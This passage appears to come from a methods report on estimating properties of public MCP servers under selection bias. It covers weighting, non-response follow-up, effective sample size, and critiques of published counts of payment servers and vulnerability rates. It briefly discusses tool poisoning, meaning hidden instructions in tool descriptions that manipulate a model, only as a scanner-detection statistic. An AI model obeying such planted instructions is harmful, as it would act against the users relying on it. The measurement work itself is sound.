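This is the true rate. Another way to do the calculation is to let each server that started stand for similar ones that didn't. A server without credentials had an 80% chance of starting, so it counts as 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 servers. A server that needs credentials had a 10% chance, so it counts as 10. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If *N* is the number of servers on the list and *pᵢ* is the probability that server *i* starts,

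estimated rate = (1 / *N*) × the sum of 1 / *pᵢ* over the measured servers that have the property

Researchers can estimate *pᵢ* from several characteristics at once, such as programming language, registry and age. In Huang and colleagues' study, 86.3% of Python servers and 11.9% of Rust servers started, so each Python server that started would count as 1.16 servers and each Rust server as 8.4. These weights would restore the mix of languages, but they wouldn't correct for servers that failed because the researchers lacked an account, unless the researchers also recorded which servers need one.

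Weighting assumes that within each group, the servers that start have the property as often as those that fail. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random. It is plausible when servers fail because an old package has vanished, but less so when they fail for lack of an account. Suppose the researchers used free test accounts, which note-taking services often offer and banks rarely do. The 400 servers that start with credentials might then have a rate of only 30%, while the rate for all 4,000 is still 60%. Weighting now gives

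0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%

This is 12 points too low, and the usual formula would attach a margin of error of only about 2 points.

The researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the measured servers. They would find that 120 of the 400 can act irreversibly, whether the rate among the 3,600 failures was 30%, as weighting assumes, or 63%, as it actually is. Manski therefore calls the assumption non-refutable. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* likewise warns that researchers can't test it with the respondents' data alone.

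Weighting can make an estimate worse. If only 10% of those 400 servers could act irreversibly, the unweighted estimate would be 19.2%, and weighting would lower it to 16%. Large weights also magnify mistakes, since one wrong label on a server that needs credentials counts ten times. If no servers of a particular kind start, there are none to weight.

### A sample weighted by popularity

Weighting is much safer when researchers set the selection probabilities themselves by drawing a random sample. Díaz and colleagues did this in their study of practices for guiding coding agents. They included every repository in the most popular group and drew 1,000 from each of three less popular groups.

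| Stars | Repositories | Selected | Weight | Lost before analysis | With at least one practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2,807 | 2,807 | 1.00 | 2.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 or more, outside the top group | 3,665 | 1,000 | 3.67 | 3.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 15,941 | 1,000 | 15.94 | 11.8% | 33.7% |
| None | 93,798 | 1,000 | 93.80 | 14.4% | 17.4% |

Pooling all the analysed repositories without weights would give about 49%, because the most popular group makes up half of the sample but only 2.4% of the population. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 21.7%. The variance formula that Gorostidi and colleagues present for stratified samples gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

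The size of the correction depends on the practice. For files of written rules for agents, the share falls from 51.2% in the most popular group to 16.2% overall, about a third as high. For files that assign human reviewers to parts of the code, it falls from 22.4% to 3.7%, about a sixth as high. Díaz and colleagues suggest that this second practice may mostly reflect whether a project has a team.

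The weights correct for how Díaz and colleagues chose repositories, but not for the repositories they lost. Only 6.4% of the selected repositories are missing, but they represent about 13.4% of the population because losses were highest in the group without stars, which has the largest weight. Applying worst-case bounds in each group gives an overall range of 19.0% to 32.5%, not including sampling error.

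Díaz and colleagues point out that if the lost repositories were mostly short-lived experiments, few of them would have had such practices. If the lost repositories in each group had these practices no more often than the surviving ones, the upper limit would fall to 21.7%. They add that nobody can check this, because the lost repositories no longer exist.

Two other errors remain, probably in opposite directions. All the repositories had agent activity before August 2025, and early users of agents may adopt these practices more often than later ones. The search covered only standard file names, so it missed teams that use other names. The weighted share also depends on the population chosen, and is 27.9% among repositories where agents had proposed at least two changes.

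### Repairing a random sample of the failures

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to deal with people who don't answer a mailed questionnaire. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* describes how interviewers visit a random sample of these people and researchers combine their answers with the mailed ones.

For the 10,000 servers, the researchers would pick 100 of the 4,800 failures at random and get every one running, even if they had to pay for subscriptions. About 50 of the 100 would be able to act irreversibly. Each repaired server represents 48 failures, so the estimated total able to act irreversibly is 1,200 + 50 × 48, or 3,600 servers, which is 36% of the list.

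The rate among the failures has a margin of error of about 10 points. Since the failures make up 48% of the servers, the margin for the overall rate is 0.48 × 10, or about 5 points. The method doesn't depend on why servers fail, so it would give about 36% even in the case where weighting gave 24%.

Suppose the researchers instead fix 1,000 easy cases from the 1,200 failures that need no credentials, and 200 of the repaired servers (20%) can act irreversibly. The study now covers 6,200 servers, of which 1,400 can act irreversibly. The observed rate falls from 23.1% to 22.6%, which is further from the truth, and the worst-case bounds only narrow to between 14% and 52%. The 100 random repairs are far more informative because they include the hardest servers to run in the right proportion.

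The researchers must keep the two groups separate when they calculate the result. If they combined the 100 repaired servers with the 5,200 that started, they would get 23.6% and lose almost all the benefit of the repairs.

Researchers must also draw the sample from all the failures. Baltes and Ralph question whether random sampling means much after researchers have excluded 99% of a population. Similarly, if a team first discards every server that needs a company account, a random sample of the rest gives no information about the discarded ones.

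Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everybody in the follow-up sample would answer, but some servers will not start despite every repair. If 10 of the 100 never start and 45 of the other 90 can act irreversibly, the rate among the 100 is between 45% and 55%, and the overall estimate is between 33.6% and 38.4%, before sampling error. Those 10 servers add less than 5 percentage points of uncertainty, compared with 48 from the original 4,800 failures.

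A determined follow-up can reach most people who don't answer a survey at first. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states that received about 53,000 replies, with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,300 people who hadn't replied and got answers from more than 90% of them by using payments and a shorter questionnaire. Researchers who repair servers can also shorten their test, for example by requesting only the list of tools.

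Cost is the usual reason for following up only some of the missing cases. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone calls to a random part of the sample. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) notes that subsampling lets an organisation concentrate its resources on the selected cases.

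### How much 5,200 servers are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to measure how much information a non-random sample contains. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error of a sample average as the product of three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how much the property varies across the population. For a yes-or-no property with true rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The data defect correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the property. It is negative when servers with the property are less likely than others to be in the sample.

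The formula is exact for any sample if the recorded values are correct. For a yes-or-no property, it gives the same error as the exclusion formula but also allows a comparison with random sampling.

In the server example, *f* is 0.52, *σ* is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48, and the error is −0.129. Solving for *ρ* gives

*ρ* = −0.129 / (0.961 × 0.48) = −0.28

A small random sample of *n* servers has an average squared error of about *σ*² / *n*. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

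effective size = *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*² = 1.083 / 0.0785 ≈ 14

The 5,200 servers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 14 randomly chosen servers, if researchers could get all 14 to run. The 1,000 easy repairs would lower the size of this equivalent random sample to about 13, while the 100 random repairs would raise it to about 400, because the combined estimate has the same margin of error as a random sample of that size.

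The effective sample size depends on the share of the population in the sample, not on the number of servers. If 520,000 of a million servers started, with the same rates in each group, they would still be worth only 14 randomly chosen servers, but the usual margin of error would shrink to 0.1 percentage points. Meng calls this false confidence from larger samples the Big Data Paradox.

A real example comes from surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which could be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 the survey's effective sample size was below 10, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A panel with about 1,000 responses per round was much more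 accurate, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The Facebook survey didn't weight its responses by education or race, which explains part of the error. But a US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points. The people who answered must have differed from those who didn't in ways these weights couldn't correct.

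Meng stresses that researchers can't estimate *ρ* from the sample itself, because *ρ* depends on the cases they didn't observe. They need the true rate or a follow-up study. Values from similar studies can suggest a plausible range. For example, *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculates *ρ* for each state in a poll for the 2024 US election by comparing the responses with the result. A follow-up in one study of MCP servers could suggest a range for another study, provided that both measure the same property and lose servers for similar reasons.

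### Sensitivity analysis and selection models

Without a follow-up, researchers can at least show how the result changes with what they assume about the missing servers. This is called sensitivity analysis. If *δ* is the difference in percentage points between the rate among the failed servers and the 23.1% among those that started,

true rate = 23.1% + 0.48 × *δ*

| Assumed difference (*δ*) | Rate among failed servers | Overall rate |
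|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 13.1% | 18.3% |
| 0 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| +10 points | 33.1% | 27.9% |
| +20 points | 43.1% | 32.7% |
| +30 points | 53.1% | 37.5% |

The most useful number is often the difference at which a conclusion fails. Suppose the researchers want to claim that fewer than a third of the servers can act irreversibly. The claim holds only if *δ* is below about 21 points, which means that fewer than about 44% of the failed servers can act irreversibly. A reader who knows that most of the failed servers need credentials may find such a low share hard to believe.

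For the election poll, Dominitz and Manski made the modest assumption that support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among people who didn't answer than among those who did. The estimate fell from 54.4% to 49.5%, with a total margin of error of 5.1 points, so the poll no longer showed who was ahead.

Researchers can use selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, to try to estimate the difference instead of assuming it. One equation predicts whether a server starts, and another predicts whether it can act irreversibly. The model allows unrecorded factors to affect both outcomes. For example, a connection to a bank's internal systems makes a server both harder to start and more powerful.

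The correction relies on an assumed distribution for these unrecorded factors, usually a bell curve. To avoid depending on that assumption alone, researchers also need a variable that affects whether a server starts but is unrelated to what it can do. They can create one by choosing some servers at random for extra repair attempts.

Suppose 52% of servers start with normal effort, and 23.1% of those can act irreversibly. With extra effort, 60% start, and 26% of those can act irreversibly. About 45% of the servers that started only with extra effort must then be able to act irreversibly, because 0.52 × 23.1% + 0.08 × 45% is about 0.60 × 26%. This is good evidence that servers that are harder to start are more powerful. But 40% of the servers still haven't started, and the estimate for them depends on how the model extrapolates this pattern. Following up on a random sample of them would measure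 some directly.

### What to report

Besides the exclusion funnel, researchers should publish the inclusion rate for every group that might matter. In the invented study, 80% of the servers without credentials started, compared with 10% of the others. This is the most important fact for a reader, and an overall start rate of 52% would hide it. If researchers also publish the results for each server, other teams can try different weights.

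The estimate and its bounds should appear for each population that a reader might have in mind. For Huang and colleagues' signal, the results would look like this:

| Population | Number | Without a label | Share with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triaged servers | 4,806 | 0 | 16.4% |
| Local open-source servers that they tried to start | 7,222 | 2,416 | 10.9% to 44.4% |
| Open-source listings | 17,919 | 13,113 | 4.4% to 77.6% |
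| All listings | 21,097 | 16,291 | 3.7% to 80.9% |

The last two rows describe listings, which may include copies. Their ranges are so wide that the study provides very little information about the registries as a whole, even though its figure for the triaged servers is precise.

A study should state the assumption behind any narrower estimate. A clear summary of the invented study might read: "Of the 5,200 servers that started, 23.1% can act irreversibly. Among all 10,000 listed servers, the share is between 12% and 60%. After repairing 100 randomly chosen failures, we estimate that share at 36%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points."

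These figures apply only to the 10,000 servers on the list. If capture-recapture suggested that 2,000 public servers were missing from it, the worst-case bounds for all 12,000 would be 10% and 67%, and the follow-up would provide no information about the missing 2,000.

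## Checking a published claim about risk

The corrections in the previous section need the researchers' own data. A reviewer, policymaker or journalist usually has only the published claim, but can find most of its weak points by asking six questions in order:

1. What did the researchers count: servers, tools, downloads, tool calls or a scanner's reports?
2. Which lists or searches did the items come from, and when?
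3. What did the researchers drop, and why?
4. How might the dropped cases differ in the property that the claim is about?
5. Does the number measure a capability, a flaw or a harm?
6. Which wording do the data support?

For the fifth question, a capability is something a tool can do, such as send money. A flaw is a mistake in how it works, such as failing to check who requested a payment. A harm is a bad outcome, such as a customer losing money. A payment tool is meant to send money, so that capability alone isn't a flaw. Many flaws also never lead to a harm.

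### The count of payment servers

Stein reports that the number of MCP servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count was part of a trial monitoring project with UK financial authorities, and Stein warns that the trend towards cryptocurrency tools could add to risks for the whole financial system.

Each server counts once, regardless of how many payment tools or users it has. A language model rated each server on a five-level scale. A server at level 0 has no payment functions, and one at level 1 only displays information, such as past payments. At level 2 the server creates a payment request or link, at level 3 it pays through a company such as Stripe or PayPal, and at level 4 it pays directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency.

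In the main text, Stein describes the 1,578 servers as having "payment execution capabilities", which suggests levels 3 and 4. But the caption of the accompanying chart refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include servers that only display past payments. The chart divides the servers by level, so readers should check which levels the total includes before writing that 1,578 servers can send money.

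The scale also leaves out general-purpose tools. One worked example in the model's instructions gives level 0 to a server that can run any command on a computer, because the server isn't focused on payments. But an agent that controls a browser could buy something on a shop's website. The count therefore covers dedicated payment tools and may miss a common way for agents to pay.

The servers came from GitHub and Smithery, and Stein dropped those without stars or clear documentation. The model was also instructed to assume that a server isn't for payments if its documentation doesn't mention payments. The data doesn't include private systems. All of this lowers the count, so 1,578 is a minimum for payment servers in general if the labels are right.

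Excluding private tools may also partly explain why the payment tools in the sample are concentrated in cryptocurrency. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet and publish code that uses it, but a tool for bank transfers usually needs a bank's cooperation and may stay private.

### What 83% agreement means

Six people labelled random samples of servers to test the payment ratings. They agreed with the model in 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.42. Raw agreement can be high here simply because most servers have nothing to do with payments. If 8% of servers have payment tools, someone who always answered "no payments" would be right 92% of the time. Kappa allows for this, and 0.42 is only moderate. Some of the disagreements may be about the level rather than whether a server handles payments at all, in which case the total is more reliable than these figures suggest.

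When a property is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. Suppose 1,000 of the 19,388 servers have payment tools and the model finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 3.7% of the other 18,388, it adds about 680 false alarms, for a total of about 1,580. The model would classify about 96% of all servers correctly, but about 43% of the servers it counted would have no payment tools.

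Researchers could settle much of this by labelling a modest number of servers by hand. Labelling 200 of the 1,578 servers would give the share of false alarms to within about 7 percentage points. They could then label 500 of the other 17,810. If none of those had a payment tool, they could be 95% confident that the model missed at most about 110 payment servers.

### Whether the share rose

The number of servers with payment tools grew 34-fold, while the number of all public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, from 4,888 to 177,436. Servers and tools are different units, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The useful comparison is the share of servers with payment tools at each date.

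In February 2026 the share was 1,578 of 19,388 servers, or 8.1%. Stein's text doesn't include the total number of servers for January 2025. If there were 577, the share was also 8.1% then, so it has risen since only if there were more than 577.

The tool counts allow a rough guess at whether the payment share rose. If 577 servers had 4,888 tools, they averaged 8.5 each, so the share rose only if the early servers averaged fewer. In the full dataset, servers with signs of AI assistance average 11.7 tools and the others 8.1. Only 6% of new servers had such signs in January 2025, so the average then may have been about 8.3. That would give about 586 servers and a payment share of 8.0%, almost the same as a year later. But if the early servers averaged only 5 tools, the share rose from 4.8% to 8.1%. Stein offers the dataset on request, so anyone can count the servers before claiming a rise.

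Totals from other sources can't replace the missing total. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists 4,774 servers in the directory MCP.so on 27 March 2025. Dividing 47 by 4,774 gives a payment share of 1%, which would then appear to have risen eightfold. But the 4,774 figure is two months too late and comes from a directory that Stein didn't use. It also includes many entries that Stein's filters would probably have removed, since Guo and colleagues later judged only 43% of MCP.so's server records valid. Even Smithery, which Stein did use, listed 2,942 servers that day, more than the 2,437 Smithery servers in Stein's final dataset almost a year later.

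Deleted servers affect the share only if payment servers disappeared at a different rate from others. Stein also mentions a "corresponding growth in downloads" of payment servers. Monthly downloads of all servers grew about 175-fold, so downloads of payment servers could have grown 100-fold and still fallen as a share of the total.

| Possible wording | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "A language model identified 1,578 public MCP servers with payment tools in February 2026, up from 47 in January 2025." | Yes, if the report also mentions the uncertain labels |
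| "At least 1,578 MCP servers can make payments." | Only if the labels are right and the total excludes levels 1 and 2 |
| "Developers are turning to payment tools." | No, because the share of servers may not have changed |
| "AI agents make 34 times as many payments as a year ago." | No, because the study didn't count payments |
| "Payments by AI agents are destabilizing the financial system." | No, because the study measured a capability and not a harm |

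To check the last two claims, researchers would need the kind of data Stein proposes collecting next, such as agents' share of all transactions and how concentrated their transactions are in particular markets or short periods.

### Vulnerability rates from 7% to 86%

Published figures on how many MCP servers have security flaws seem to contradict one another. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 servers, or 86.0%. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,899 servers and reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description that manipulate the model) in 5.5%. Its April 2026 revision gives the same two percentages.

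| Study | Sample | Detector | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars | Three code analysers, one of them on only some servers | Any of 51 classes of weakness | 86.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,292 open-source servers | A language model that reads the code | Possible access to files outside a tool's purpose | 65.7% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers from the official registry | 31 text patterns | Any high-severity finding | 11.1% |
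| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers from an official collection and GitHub | SonarQube, a general code analyser | Any of eight kinds of vulnerability | 7.2% |

The choice of denominator can change a figure greatly. Huang and colleagues flagged 2,818 servers, which is 65.7% of those they analysed but only 13.4% of the 21,097 in their catalogue. Quoting 13.4% as the vulnerability rate assumes that all 16,805 servers without results are free of flaws. The rate of flagged servers in the whole catalogue could be anywhere from 13.4%, if none of those servers were flagged, to 93.0%, if all of them were.

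Detectors also differ in how often their findings are correct. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and confirmed 56% of them, ranging from 17% for one class of flaw to 93% for another. Kraishan therefore corrected each class separately, which lowered the overall high-severity rate from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Kraishan considers uncorrected rates from different studies, such as the 7.2%, not comparable.

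Kumar and colleagues don't report how many of their 15,962 findings are correct. They used a language model to draft 54 of their search queries and refined these until they ran without errors, but a query that runs can still flag harmless code. But they also sent demonstrations of flaws to the servers' developers, so at least some findings are real.

A server counts toward the 86.0% if it has even one finding, so the rate is sensitive to the size of the code. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of files at random will flag 18% of flawless servers with 10 files and 87% of those with 100. Kraishan's data suggest that size matters in practice. With popularity and age held constant, the odds of a high-severity finding nearly doubled with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the number of files.

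The studies also check for different problems. Missing checks on who may use a server or its functions make up about 46% of the findings in *MCP-in-SoS*. A server that runs only on its user's own computer may not need such checks, so a correct finding isn't always a flaw. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, the most common problem was exposed passwords and keys, which affected 3.6% of servers.

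Similar numbers can be as misleading as conflicting ones. Kraishan's corrected 7.6% is close to the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues, but most of it comes from servers open to a network without proper protection. Exposed passwords and keys affected only about 0.3% of Kraishan's servers after correction. The two studies differ even more on tool poisoning, with Kraishan finding no cases among 14,353 servers and Hasan and colleagues reporting 5.5%. Kraishan used text patterns, which detect only obvious hidden instructions, whereas Hasan and colleagues used a scanner designed for MCP. Their summary doesn't include the number of servers that scanner covered, so readers should check the denominator before quoting the figure.

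Popularity is unlikely to explain much of the 86.0%. In Kraishan's registry data, the most-starred tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, 7.5%. But Kumar and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues used different samples, detectors and definitions of a weakness, and collected their data seven months apart, so the published figures are not enough to determine how much each difference contributes to the 79-point gap between their results.

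Running both sets of detectors on both samples would separate some of these causes. Suppose SonarQube flagged 10% of the 222 popular Python servers, and the analysers from *MCP-in-SoS* flagged 80% of the 1,899. Most of the gap would then come from the detectors and their definitions, not the samples. Zha and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind by testing several detectors on the same 100 servers. Hasan and colleagues have published their dataset and Kumar and colleagues plan to release theirs, so other researchers could make a larger comparison.

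For now, a journalist could accurately write that scanners flag between 7% and 86% of the public MCP servers they examine, depending on the scanner and the sample. "86% of MCP servers are vulnerable" overstates the evidence, because the figure comes from unconfirmed findings in popular Python projects and may not apply to other kinds of servers. These rates don't measure harm, and neither does Padilla's finding that 91.8% of running, internet-facing servers lacked OAuth. OAuth is only one type of login, and a server that offers only public information may not need any.

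### Comparing downloads with records of use

Another way to check an estimate from public code is to compare it with usage on a particular platform, as Stein did several times. Tools for software development and other IT received 90% of server downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, which also covers some remote servers. In an appendix, however, Stein gives Smithery's share as 65%, or 75% when each use counts once for every tool on the server. The gap is therefore 10 to 25 percentage points, depending on which figure is right. In the same appendix, scientific research and technical analysis account for 3% of downloads but 23% of uses on Smithery.

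Part of the difference may be due to timing. The Smithery records cover January to August 2025, while most of the downloads came later.

Stein also gathered figures from AI companies' platforms and sorted them by occupation. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use many companies' models, and Comet is a browser agent from the search company Perplexity.

| Source | What it counts | Share for computer and mathematical occupations |
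|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Downloads, weighted by number of tools | 92.0% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes) | 58.0% |
| Claude, through its interface for developers | Usage | 51.7% |
| Claude's chatbot | Conversations | 36.0% |
| Comet | Queries | 30.4% |

All five sources show heavy use for computer work, but the share varies threefold. It varies even more for office and administrative work, which makes up 1.1% of tool downloads and 15.1% of developers' use of Claude. A policymaker who relied on downloads alone would greatly underestimate how much office work AI systems do.

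Each platform has its own selected group of users, so none is a neutral standard. OpenRouter attracts developers, and a programming task can involve far more text than a short question, which raises programming's share of tokens. Claude's chatbot isn't available in China. Comet's data cover only people who chose that browser. The chatbot figures also include many conversations in which no agent acted. Agreement between such different groups is good evidence that computer work is a major use, but it can't establish the exact share.

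Stein also cites Anthropic's 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which used records from the company's developer interface and its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Stein, the study found that most agent activity was in software engineering, with some early experiments in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. This supports the general pattern in the download data, but Claude Code is made for programmers, so its users would show that pattern even if agents elsewhere mostly did other work.

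These records can't confirm that action tools rose to 65% of downloads. Stein found no platform study that reports separate shares for reading, reasoning and action tools.

For payments, a survey may be more informative than any of these sources. Stein cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), in which 44% of 69 practitioners described agents for finance and banking. Business management, finance and customer service together account for only 5% of server downloads. The 69 practitioners are also a small, selected group, and an agent built for a bank can't necessarily move money. But the contrast suggests that much of the financial use of agents is in systems that a search of public code won't find.

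### When a biased estimate is enough

Supporters of this kind of monitoring can reply that imperfect information is better than none. Public code is easy to collect and can reveal new tools early, as it did with calendar tools. Stein also gives the example of a server for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became official in April. Coinbase did not announce a wallet for agents on its website until the middle of the year, and such wallets had not yet appeared in surveys of regulated companies when Stein wrote.

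Biased data can still support a decision if the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range of the true count. Suppose a financial regulator would start asking banks about agent payments if at least 200 public servers could make them. Stein's count of 1,578 servers justifies the inquiry unless more than 87% of them were counted by mistake. Private systems missing from the count could only strengthen the case. The same data are also good enough for choosing which public servers to inspect first, or for discovering a kind of tool the regulator hadn't known about.

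Decisions based on a trend need more care. The count can be incomplete, as long as it misses payment servers and other servers equally often. The regulator should keep the searches, filters and labelling model the same from month to month, and rerun old data whenever one of them changes.

A biased count is not enough to estimate losses, set limits on agent payments or declare an area safe. Stein found 186 healthcare servers, about 1% of the total. A health ministry can't conclude from this that hospitals rarely use agents, because hospitals have strong reasons to keep such tools private.

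Monitoring can do harm if it directs attention to whatever is easiest to count. A regulator with ten inspectors might send nine to examine public cryptocurrency projects, because the number of servers rose there, and leave one for all the agents inside banks. Asking AI companies for their records would help only partly, because Stein expects that the companies don't monitor the highest-stakes uses. Surveying a random sample of banks would take longer and cost more per answer, but it would cover the private systems that matter most for this decision.
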